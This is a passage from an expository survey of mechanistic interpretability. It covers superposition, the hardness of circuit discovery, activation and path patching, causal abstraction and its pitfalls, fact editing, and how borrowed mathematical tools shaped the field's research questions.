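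Adler and Shavit reach their upper bound by treating inputs differently depending on how many ANDs they appear in. An input that appears in few ANDs is sent to a separate code for each one, as in feature channel coding. An input that appears in many has one reusable code, and the construction uses that code's overlaps with other codes to compute the ANDs. The construction makes no errors if at most two inputs are active. For v active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about v·2ᵛ·log m. With ten active inputs, v·2ᵛ is 10,240, so the construction is practical only for extremely sparse inputs.

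Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, allow more active features but ask only how many dimensions the stored vector needs when each AND has its own output unit. The features have random directions, and each unit adds the readings of two features and compares the sum with a threshold. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give about 2,190 dimensions for every AND to be correct with high probability when the threshold is 1.5, halfway between one active feature and two. A higher threshold can reduce this to about 1,370. Raising it helps because only 45 pairs have both features active, while about ten million have exactly one and could produce a false positive.

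Requiring the average number of errors to approach zero is stricter and takes about 2,580 and 1,520 dimensions. An unusually high reading for one active feature can cause errors in many of its ANDs at once, so a few inputs can raise the average even if most produce no errors. The formulas become exact only as the numbers of features grow, so these figures are approximate.

### Does training produce computation in superposition?

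A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Training seemed to have found such weights, because the network did better than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network embedded its inputs in random directions that overlapped slightly, and a residual connection carried the overlap through to the output. This was equivalent to training the 50 neurons on a different target:

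y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes each input into the targets for the others. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. Up to a point, its advantage grew with the size of M. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. The neurons had mainly learned to reproduce part of the mixing, instead of computing 100 separate functions.

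Heimersheim, who co-wrote that critique, then helped to find a version that probably does compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. With squared error, one error of 1 adds less to the loss than two errors of 0.8 (1 compared with 1.28), so a network can sometimes lower its loss by ignoring some features completely. With the fourth power, the single error adds more (1 compared with 0.82). The network trained with squared error learned half of the features and ignored the others, while the new one learned all 100 about equally well. A network that computed only half of them would have had about 26 times the new network's loss, even with the best constant guess for the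 rest.

The trained network gave each feature a sparse code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. When the researchers moved the activation values for one feature onto the neurons of another with a code of the same length, the output always switched to the second feature. They could also rebuild the network from its codes and three numbers, with only 13% more loss. Hand-designed codes with little overlap worked equally well. The learned codes resemble the random codes of Hänni and colleagues, but training does not always produce sparse codes. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in networks trained to compute all pairwise ANDs.

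### Why study Boolean formulas?

Most of the evidence for these codes comes from very small networks, usually trained on Boolean formulas. Adler and colleagues argue that these formulas are practical to study because researchers can generate as many examples as they want and control exactly how many features there are and how they interact, while familiar problems such as overfitting still occur. They also argue that ReLU neurons naturally compute a "soft" AND, ReLU(x + y − b), where x and y are real numbers and the network learns b. They suspect that soft Boolean logic is central to many more complex computations.

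The practical argument is a convincing reason to begin with Boolean formulas, but the claim about larger models is still a conjecture. The sines and cosines Llama uses to add, and the curve Haiku uses to count, do not look much like Boolean logic. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may take many values and that many may not be sparse.

Reading codes from signs is also harder in a transformer. In the small networks, each column of weights belongs to a known input. A transformer's MLP reads from the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, so the signs of its input weights are also arbitrary. Adler and colleagues propose splitting each weight matrix into a part that decodes the previous layer's features and a part that writes the next layer's codes. They have only preliminary results, on networks with a single hidden layer.

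### Counting circuits and linear regions

If a network's computation graph has 100 edges, a circuit can include or omit each one, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take 40 trillion years.

Listing everything a network does is no easier. A ReLU neuron is on for inputs on one side of a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, and off on the other side. In any region where no neuron switches, the network is just a linear function. If n hyperplanes lie in general position in a space of d dimensions, the number of regions is

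R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. Three lines in a plane, for example, give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. To prove the formula, we add the hyperplanes one at a time. The earlier ones cut the new hyperplane into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two, so

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

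One layer of 100 neurons with ten inputs can have up to about 1.9 × 10¹³ regions. With 100 or more inputs, every on/off pattern is possible, so the maximum is again 2¹⁰⁰. Most of these regions may never contain a realistic input, but an explanation that described each linear piece separately would still be far too long to read.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. A set of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, but finding the ten largest numbers is easy. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, therefore asked whether an algorithm could find a circuit without trying most of the candidates. They studied MLPs and treated each neuron as a unit.

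One of their basic problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. They proved that this is NP-hard. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but no method can find one quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the circuit must match the network on every input, even checking it can be hard, and the problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which probably contains harder problems than NP does.

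The problem remains hard even when restricted to shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also considered five kinds of approximation. A method might find a circuit that exceeds the smallest size by at most a fixed number of neurons, or by at most a chosen factor. It might fail in only a few cases, give the right answer with high probability, or always give the right answer and usually run quickly. For many of the hard problems, they proved that none of the five is possible under standard assumptions.

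These are worst-case results, and trained networks may have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider worst-case analysis appropriate because so little is known about that structure. Their proofs imply that any method that finds circuits quickly in trained networks must rely on a property that not all networks have.

The problem becomes tractable if we ask only for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one part whose removal would break it, but may also contain parts it doesn't need. To find one, we order the network's parts and consider removing the first part, the first two, and so on. The full network produces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so somewhere in the sequence removing one more part breaks it. By repeatedly testing the midpoint and halving the range, we can find such a part among 100 in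 seven tests.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how weak this guarantee is compared with three stronger ones. Its example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The output is the exclusive or (⊕) of all six parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Part a equals x₂, parts b and c equal x₁, parts d and e equal x₁ ⊕ x₂, and part f is always 0. Parts b and c cancel, as do d and e, so the network outputs x₂.

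| Type of circuit | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part | a, b, c, d, e |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part | a, b, c |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts | b, d |
| Cardinally minimal | As above, and no working circuit is smaller | a |

We can remove b and c together from the locally minimal circuit because they cancel, even though the circuit seems to need all three of its parts. The subset-minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts, but it computes x₂ indirectly instead of using the part that already equals x₂.

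Many circuit-finding methods go through a network's parts once, removing each one that seems unnecessary, so 100 parts take 100 tests. Repeating this until no single part can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit and takes at most 5,050 tests. That number is manageable, but each test usually covers only a sample of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues use the difference between matching a network on known inputs and matching it on all inputs to help explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour on the inputs tested but fails on others.

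## Causal inference: testing what a representation does

A network can contain information that it never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a very small example. Their network turns a number x into three hidden units and then combines them with fixed weights:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe on h₁ recovers x perfectly, but h₁ has an outgoing weight of zero, so changing h₁ doesn't affect the output. Because h₂ is always zero, a probe on it recovers nothing about x, but changing h₂ would change the output. Only h₃ both carries x and passes it to the output.

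Probing can't distinguish h₁ from h₃, because they always have the same value. To tell them apart, we have to change one and see what happens. Causal inference provides the concepts for doing this systematically. Statisticians and computer scientists developed it mainly for fields such as medicine, where experiments are expensive or impossible.

### Mediators and their effects

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables that directly influence it. An intervention, written do(z = c), replaces the equation for z with z = c and leaves the other equations unchanged.

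In medicine, researchers have to infer a causal model's equations from data, and they can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug. A trained network is much easier to study because its computation graph is already a structural causal model with known equations. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that researchers can also run the same sentence under any intervention.

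A mediator is a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Aspirin is then a mediator. Let x be the treatment, z(x) the mediator's value under that treatment, and y(x, z) the outcome. Changing x to x′ has three effects:

total = y(x′, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x))

direct = y(x′, z(x)) − y(x, z(x))

indirect = y(x, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x))

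The direct effect is what the drug would do if patients took no more aspirin than before. The indirect effect is what the extra aspirin would do without the drug. These two effects need not add up to the total effect. For example, if z(x) = x and y = x·z, raising x from 1 to 2 has a total effect of 3, but the direct and indirect effects are 1 each.

Vig and colleagues used these definitions to study gender bias in language models, mainly GPT-2. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it has when the word is "man".

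They applied the same method to attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 Small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. The sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect in every model tested, so the heads mostly acted independently.

A researcher using mediation analysis must choose which mediators to examine and what values to replace theirs with. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) compares the candidate mediators, which include neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions. The replacement value might be zero, an average, or the value from another prompt. Different choices can give different answers about the same network.

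### Patching activations and tracing facts

Researchers usually measure indirect effects by activation patching. For example, to find which parts of a model supply a landmark's location, they run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store an activation. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replace the corresponding activation with the stored one, and let the later layers compute as usual. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the stored activation carries enough information about the landmark to determine the answer.

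Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a variant called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It requires three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle", so the model usually fails to answer "Seattle".
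3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

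Meng and colleagues then restored activations in early layers while holding the MLP outputs at the same token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so the effect of those layers must pass through the MLPs. They saw no such change when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

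### A circuit for choosing between two names

An attention head can affect the output directly or through later heads, and activation patching measures both effects together. Path patching separates them by replacing the head's activation only along chosen paths. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two scores was 3.56.

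Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. For each head, they ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then repeated the original run using the head's activation from the altered sentence, but only along paths to the output that pass through no other head. For a few late heads, this changed the output substantially. Three of these heads, called "name movers", attend mostly to Mary and copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers fed a name through one of these heads' W_OV matrices and converted the result to token scores, that name was in the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

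Next, they patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads that reduce attention to John. When they patched the paths into those heads' values, they found earlier heads that detect that John has already appeared. The circuit therefore finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one. The suppression relies more on the position of John's first mention than on the name itself.

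The complete circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit retained 87% of the score difference. They also used the circuit to predict that an extra mention of Mary would confuse the model if it relies on detecting repetition. Adding sentences like "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. When they added another mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

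Other tests were less reassuring. Removing all the name movers from the full model reduced the score difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Removing a component can therefore have little effect even if the model normally relies on it heavily. A complete circuit should respond to such removals as the full model does, but there are too many combinations of heads to try them all. A greedy search found a set of heads whose removal from both left their score differences 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original score difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads matched the intact model at least as well as the larger circuit did, so good performance did not single out one circuit.

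### Putting Tuesday into a question about Friday

Patching one component shows that it matters, but it does not test an explanation of how all the variables fit together. Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction for this purpose. It compares a network with an algorithm, which is itself a small structural causal model. For questions such as "What day is two days after Friday?", the algorithm could have a day D, an offset O and an answer A, with Monday as 0:

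A = (D + O) mod 7

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) explains that we first need a map that assigns each of the algorithm's variables a separate part of the network's state. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on these parts have the same effects as interventions on the corresponding variables. In practice, researchers use interchange interventions, which insert only values that the network produces on some real input.

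On the weekday circle, we run the network on the question about Friday and replace Friday's coordinates with Tuesday's. If P is the matrix with columns u and v, the new activation is

h̃ = h_Fri + PPᵀ(h_Tue − h_Fri) = h_Fri + 1.524u + 1.216v

We leave everything else about the activation unchanged. Without the patch, the answer is Sunday. If later layers use the circle to determine the day, the answer should change to Thursday. If it stays Sunday, the network either doesn't use the circle or has already copied the day elsewhere.

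One correct answer could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of answers that match the algorithm's. Testing all 42 ordered pairs of different days with offsets from one to six gives 252 tests. A network that did not use the circle would score zero, because changing the day always changes the correct answer.

We also have to replace both coordinates in the plane. If we replace only the coordinate along u, we get (0.623, −0.434), which is closest to Sunday. A network that treats this point as Sunday will answer Tuesday.

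Even a perfect score would not show how the network gets from D and O to A. It might rotate the circle or look up the answer in a table with 49 entries. Both algorithms have the same variables and give the same answer after every swap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) therefore treats agreement with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient to show that a network implements it. To tell the two algorithms apart, we would need to find an intermediate step that only one of them has.

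The example also assumes that we know u and v. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them. It keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activation space in which swapping a chosen number of coordinates makes the network's answers match the algorithm's. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) notes that DAS can find variables spread over many neurons, which swapping individual neurons would miss.

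### Success through an inactive pathway

DAS looks for a subspace where patching changes the output in the right way, but it may find one that the network does not normally use. In the small network above, suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃. This works because the patch uses the difference in h₁ between the two runs to activate h₂, which affects the output but is always zero on real inputs.

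Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences about Mary and John. They patched in activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, which should make the model choose the wrong name. They trained DAS separately on the residual stream and on the MLP in layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task.

| Patched part | Reduction in score difference | Answers changed |
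|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that W₂ ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. The MLP's output matrix W₂ maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation don't affect its output. Yet most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions, as in the small example. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and argue that it is probably common in MLPs.

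Wu and colleagues reject the term "illusion". They apply the same test to h₃, which everyone agrees the network uses. When they remove the part of h₃'s direction that doesn't affect the output and patch with what remains, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion too.

This result depends on the shortened vector having length less than one. Makelov and colleagues patched along the whole line that such a vector spans. Doing that here gives 5 for both this vector and the illusory direction, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters. The small network is therefore a poor way to judge whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which is a much less natural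 change of coordinates.

Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is too small. They consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the score difference because several components may contribute to the same function, and three of them with effects this large could together change the answer.

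The −8% for the whole MLP is probably the most informative figure. On real inputs, swapping all of the MLP's activations does not push the model towards the wrong name. The learned direction can be used to control the model, but it does not show how the model normally chooses a name.

### When a part does more than the whole

The learned direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why this happens so often. For small changes, the effect of patching is approximately w·Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient of the output score. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, then

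w·Δ = w·Δ₁ + w·Δ₂

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In one test on film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the activation along a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of changing the entire input. The rest must then have had an effect of about −2 times the total, although the approximation is rough for changes this large.

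Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which continues to reward a larger effect even after the patch has matched the effect of actually changing the input. When they trained DAS to match that effect instead, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. With the usual objective, DAS also found effects at places inside the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

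Their comparison is simple to run because patching the whole state requires no training. It removes one common reason for believing a learned direction is right, though it does not show that the direction is wrong. On the CausalGym benchmark, for example, DAS scores are a median of two to three times those for whole-state patching, and earlier work had taken this gap as a sign that DAS found better features.

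### Matching almost any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that without the linear restriction, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
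- From every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.

Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the original input from an activation, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and output an activation that makes the network produce the same result. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network. This is the causal counterpart of a probe so powerful that it learns the task itself.

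Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, because the proof does not show that they can be learned from limited data. They used the Mary-and-John task and an algorithm with one internal variable, the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, including before the model was trained. Linear maps were nearly as accurate only once the model had finished training.

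In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers. Linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two, so only the linear maps seemed to show where the network stores the results of its comparisons.

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Results with these maps tracked the model's progress in these experiments. Linear maps can also handle some curved representations. The weekday circle, for example, lies in a plane, and swapping that plane is a linear operation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use clearly nonlinear codes, and researchers who test only linear maps are less likely to find such codes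 in larger models.

The restriction to linear maps is an assumption about how networks store information. Nothing in causal inference justifies it, so the support has to come from elsewhere, such as the evidence for linear representations. Sun and Toneva's method for comparing models depends on a similar assumption. They alter components outside each model's circuit to produce variants that should work in the same way, then check whether linear maps relate the activations of variants from different models as well as those of variants from the same model. This doesn't require anyone to identify the algorithm the models use. On the Mary-and-John task, their agreement score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families they tested, but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

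### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion about facts by changing the weights. They treated an MLP's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, they took k from the MLP's neurons at the end of "Space Needle" and searched for an output v that would produce "Paris". They then made a rank-one change:

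Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C describes how the neurons vary together on ordinary text. Multiplying by k gives Ŵk = v, so the new fact is stored exactly, while C limits the disturbance to others. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that such edits also work in layers where tracing suggests the fact is not stored, so an edit's success is weaker support for causal tracing than it seems. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit, so an edit, like a patch, can work by activating a normally inactive pathway. The search looks for a v that produces "Paris", so it can succeed wherever the MLP's output can affect the final answer, even if that layer did not store "Seattle".

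Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact, so successful edits in neighbouring layers are compatible with their account. But if they are right, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. Edits also often leave logically related facts unchanged, as we might expect if they add a new response without changing what the model uses to answer other questions.

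Causal tracing finds activations that can restore an answer when the subject is obscured, while editing finds weights that can be changed to insert a new answer. An engineer choosing where to edit should therefore compare edits directly instead of relying on tracing.

### Can a mathematical object have causes?

Buijsman raises a more basic objection in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, arguing that a trained network is an abstract mathematical object, so strictly speaking nothing in it causes anything. Electrical signals in a chip have causes and effects, but the network is the function the chip computes, and the same network can run on many different chips. On this view, saying that a head causes the model to output "Mary" is like saying that the number 3 causes 3 + 4 to be 7.

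Buijsman nevertheless defends the methods. They need counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different if some part had been different. The philosopher James Woodward requires an intervention to set its target variable, override whatever normally determines it, affect the outcome only through that variable, and be independent of other influences on the outcome. Buijsman finds that changes to a network's inputs or internal values can meet all these conditions if we replace "cause" with "dependence" in them.

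The direction of explanation is harder to account for. Causes explain effects and not the reverse, but mathematical dependence often runs both ways. Some tools even work backward from a chosen output to find the smallest change to an input that would produce it. Buijsman uses the order of execution to establish direction. In any running copy of the network, earlier steps determine later ones, and overwriting the output does not change the input.

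This is a good enough basis for activation patching, which overwrites a value partway through a run. It also means that the results are about a particular way of computing a function. The small network at the start of this section and a program that returns its input both compute y = x, but we can ask what h₃ does only in the network, because the program has no such variable.

Some explanations do not rely on the order in which a model's computations run. Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that, except in special cases, a classifier cannot satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. This explains why making a classifier fair by one definition can make it unfair by another, but patching a neuron or attention head would not reveal the reason.

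## How available mathematics influenced the choice of problems

A researcher who relied only on patching might never have asked the question that Kleinberg's fairness theorem answers. If this happens often, the tools that interpretability researchers happened to have may have influenced what they studied. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers mostly choose questions on which they can measure progress.
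2. What they can measure depends on the tools they have.
3. Interpretability researchers took most of their tools from other fields.

It follows that tools developed for other purposes partly determine which questions about neural networks receive attention.

The second premise needs qualifying because researchers can also build a tool to fit a question, as Wang and colleagues did with path patching. The argument therefore supports only a tendency for available mathematics to influence the choice of problems. Proving even that would require knowing what the same people would have studied with different tools, and historical comparisons provide only rough evidence of this.

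### Neglected, hard and unimportant questions

A neglected question is one that matters for the field's stated aims but gets little work because the common tools can't measure it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the main aims as monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, modifying their behaviour, predicting what they will do in new situations, improving how they are built, and extracting knowledge that people don't yet have.

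Many hard questions still get plenty of attention. Nobody has fully reverse-engineered a large language model, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering. Other questions get little work because little depends on them. For example, hardly anyone counts the enclosed voids in a cloud of weekday activations, and this doesn't hinder any of the aims. A question can also get little work because only one company has the necessary weights, which is a problem of access rather than measurement.

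It is difficult to show that researchers neglected a question because they lacked the tools to study it. Good evidence would be a question that people recognised as important, left alone, and then took up once someone found a way to measure the answer. The history of work on curved representations comes close to this pattern. Elman warned in 1991 that a linear method could miss part of what a network does, but studies of curves in language models multiplied only after Engels and colleagues used groups of SAE latents to find circles in 2024.

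### When the tools arrived

The table below gives an early use, not always the first, of each tool on neural networks or word vectors. Barez and colleagues trace principal component analysis to 1901. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites work from 2019 for the theory of causal abstraction, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) dates the theory's application to neural networks to 2020.

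| Tool | Field of origin | Existed by | Early use | Who carried it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier analysis | Mathematical physics | 1822 | 2023, modular addition | Nanda and colleagues, from AI safety |
| Principal component analysis | Statistics | 1901 | 1991, sentence structure | Elman, a cognitive scientist |
| Linear classifiers | Statistics | 1936 | 2015–16, probes | Mostly computational linguists |
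| Turán's theorem | Pure mathematics | 1941 | 2026, limits on superposition | Garg and colleagues, from theoretical computer science |
| Mutual information | Communications engineering | 1948 | 2015, information bottleneck | Tishby and Zaslavsky, from information theory |
| Sparse coding | Neuroscience | 1996 | 2018, word vectors; 2022–23, transformers | Computational linguists, then AI safety researchers |
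| Persistent homology | Computational topology | 2000 | 2020, classes in small networks | Naitzat and colleagues, applied mathematicians |
| Direct and indirect effects | Causal statistics | 2001 | 2020, gender bias in GPT-2 | Vig and colleagues, from computational linguistics |
| Compressed sensing | Signal processing | 2006 | 2022, toy models of superposition | Researchers at Anthropic |
| Causal abstraction | Causal inference | 2019 | 2020, language models | Geiger and colleagues, from computational linguistics |

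Availability alone cannot explain why interpretability researchers adopted some mathematical methods more widely than others. Mathematicians and statisticians had developed both persistent homology and causal mediation by about 2001, and researchers applied both to neural networks in 2020. Five years later, causal interventions were a routine part of interpretability, while topology had only a few users. This comparison is more useful than the longest delays between developing a method and applying it, since for most of that time there were no deep networks to study.

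Mediation analysis measures the effect of each neuron or attention head, while Betti numbers describe a whole layer, and researchers cannot tell from them what to change. A tool probably attracts more work when it comes with a practical test. The researchers' backgrounds also mattered, since Vig's group already belonged to a community that studied language models, while Naitzat's group worked on small classifiers.

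Researchers can also abandon a borrowed idea. Sharkey and colleagues connect early studies of single artificial neurons with neuroscience's "neuron doctrine", which treats the individual neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. The doctrine influenced where researchers looked first, but most turned to directions in activation space after finding neurons that responded to several unrelated things. Cammarata now argues for returning to single neurons.

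### Two communities with many of the same tools

Computational linguists were publishing analyses of neural language models by 2016, and in 2018 they started their own workshop, BlackboxNLP. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. When this work moved to language models, most of the community that formed around it came from outside computational linguistics, and many of its members feared that language models could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023, the community shared most of its findings on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, so many linguists did not know it existed.

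The word "mechanistic" has since acquired four meanings. In its strictest sense, it describes research that explains a network's behaviour through causal mechanisms inside it. Others use it for any study of a model's internals, for anything the newer community produces, or for all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the confusion with a popular guide that Neel Nanda wrote in 2022. Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to Meng and colleagues' paper on editing facts, but classed the paper itself as non-mechanistic. Vig's and Geiger's groups had used the technique two years earlier.

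The two communities had different motives and little contact, but both used probes, vector arithmetic, studies of single neurons, and interventions. The newcomers reinvented some of these methods, and the linguists' complaints became public in 2023. Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

This overlap suggests that researchers' aims alone did not determine their methods. It could have arisen because both groups started from the same linear algebra, or because both discovered the same facts about neural networks. The differences between the groups are more informative. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the linguists also analysed networks using linguistics and automata theory, the study of abstract machines that move between states, and that both approaches remained niche among the newcomers. In this case, researchers' mathematical background seems to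 have influenced the questions they asked.

### What counting headings and papers can show

If borrowed tools shaped the field, some mathematical traditions should be much more prominent than others. Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey has a section on sparse coding, followed by about nine pages on sparse autoencoders, and another section on causal verification. It covers the basics of information theory in an appendix, and none of its headings mention geometry, topology or combinatorics.

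Headings are a crude measure, though. The survey puts the basics of causal inference in the same appendix, although it treats interventions as essential, and it includes geometry without giving it a heading. A contents list shows how some researchers organised their subject in one year, but not why the subject developed that way.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), among other reviews, has a more serious problem because it selects papers partly by whether they use methods such as circuit analysis, SAEs, transcoders or steering vectors. Readers therefore cannot use it to find out which other tools the field has overlooked, since papers that used those tools were less likely to be included.

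Estimates of staff are closer to what we want to know. The *Shallow review* gives these rough figures for 2025:

| Research agenda | Full-time equivalents | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Representation structure and geometry | 10–50 | 13 |
| Learning dynamics | 10–50 | 14 |
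| Causal abstractions | 10–30 | 3 |

The review has no agenda for topology or combinatorics. Its compilers put a paper on topological data analysis under sparse coding, and Bhagat and colleagues' critique of compressed computation under reverse engineering. Reverse engineering researchers also use causal interventions constantly, so the last row greatly understates the influence of causal inference. The figures do suggest that sparse coding had more researchers than geometry, although the two ranges meet at 50.

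Bibliometric studies exist, but they don't address how available mathematics influenced the choice of problems. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) analysed a citation network of 185,384 papers and surveyed 138 people in natural language processing. Interpretability and analysis papers at the two main conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, and most citations to such papers came from outside the subfield. Mosbach and colleagues sorted papers by conference track, not by the mathematics in them, and even for tracks their automatic classifier achieved an F1 score of only 0.61 out of 1.

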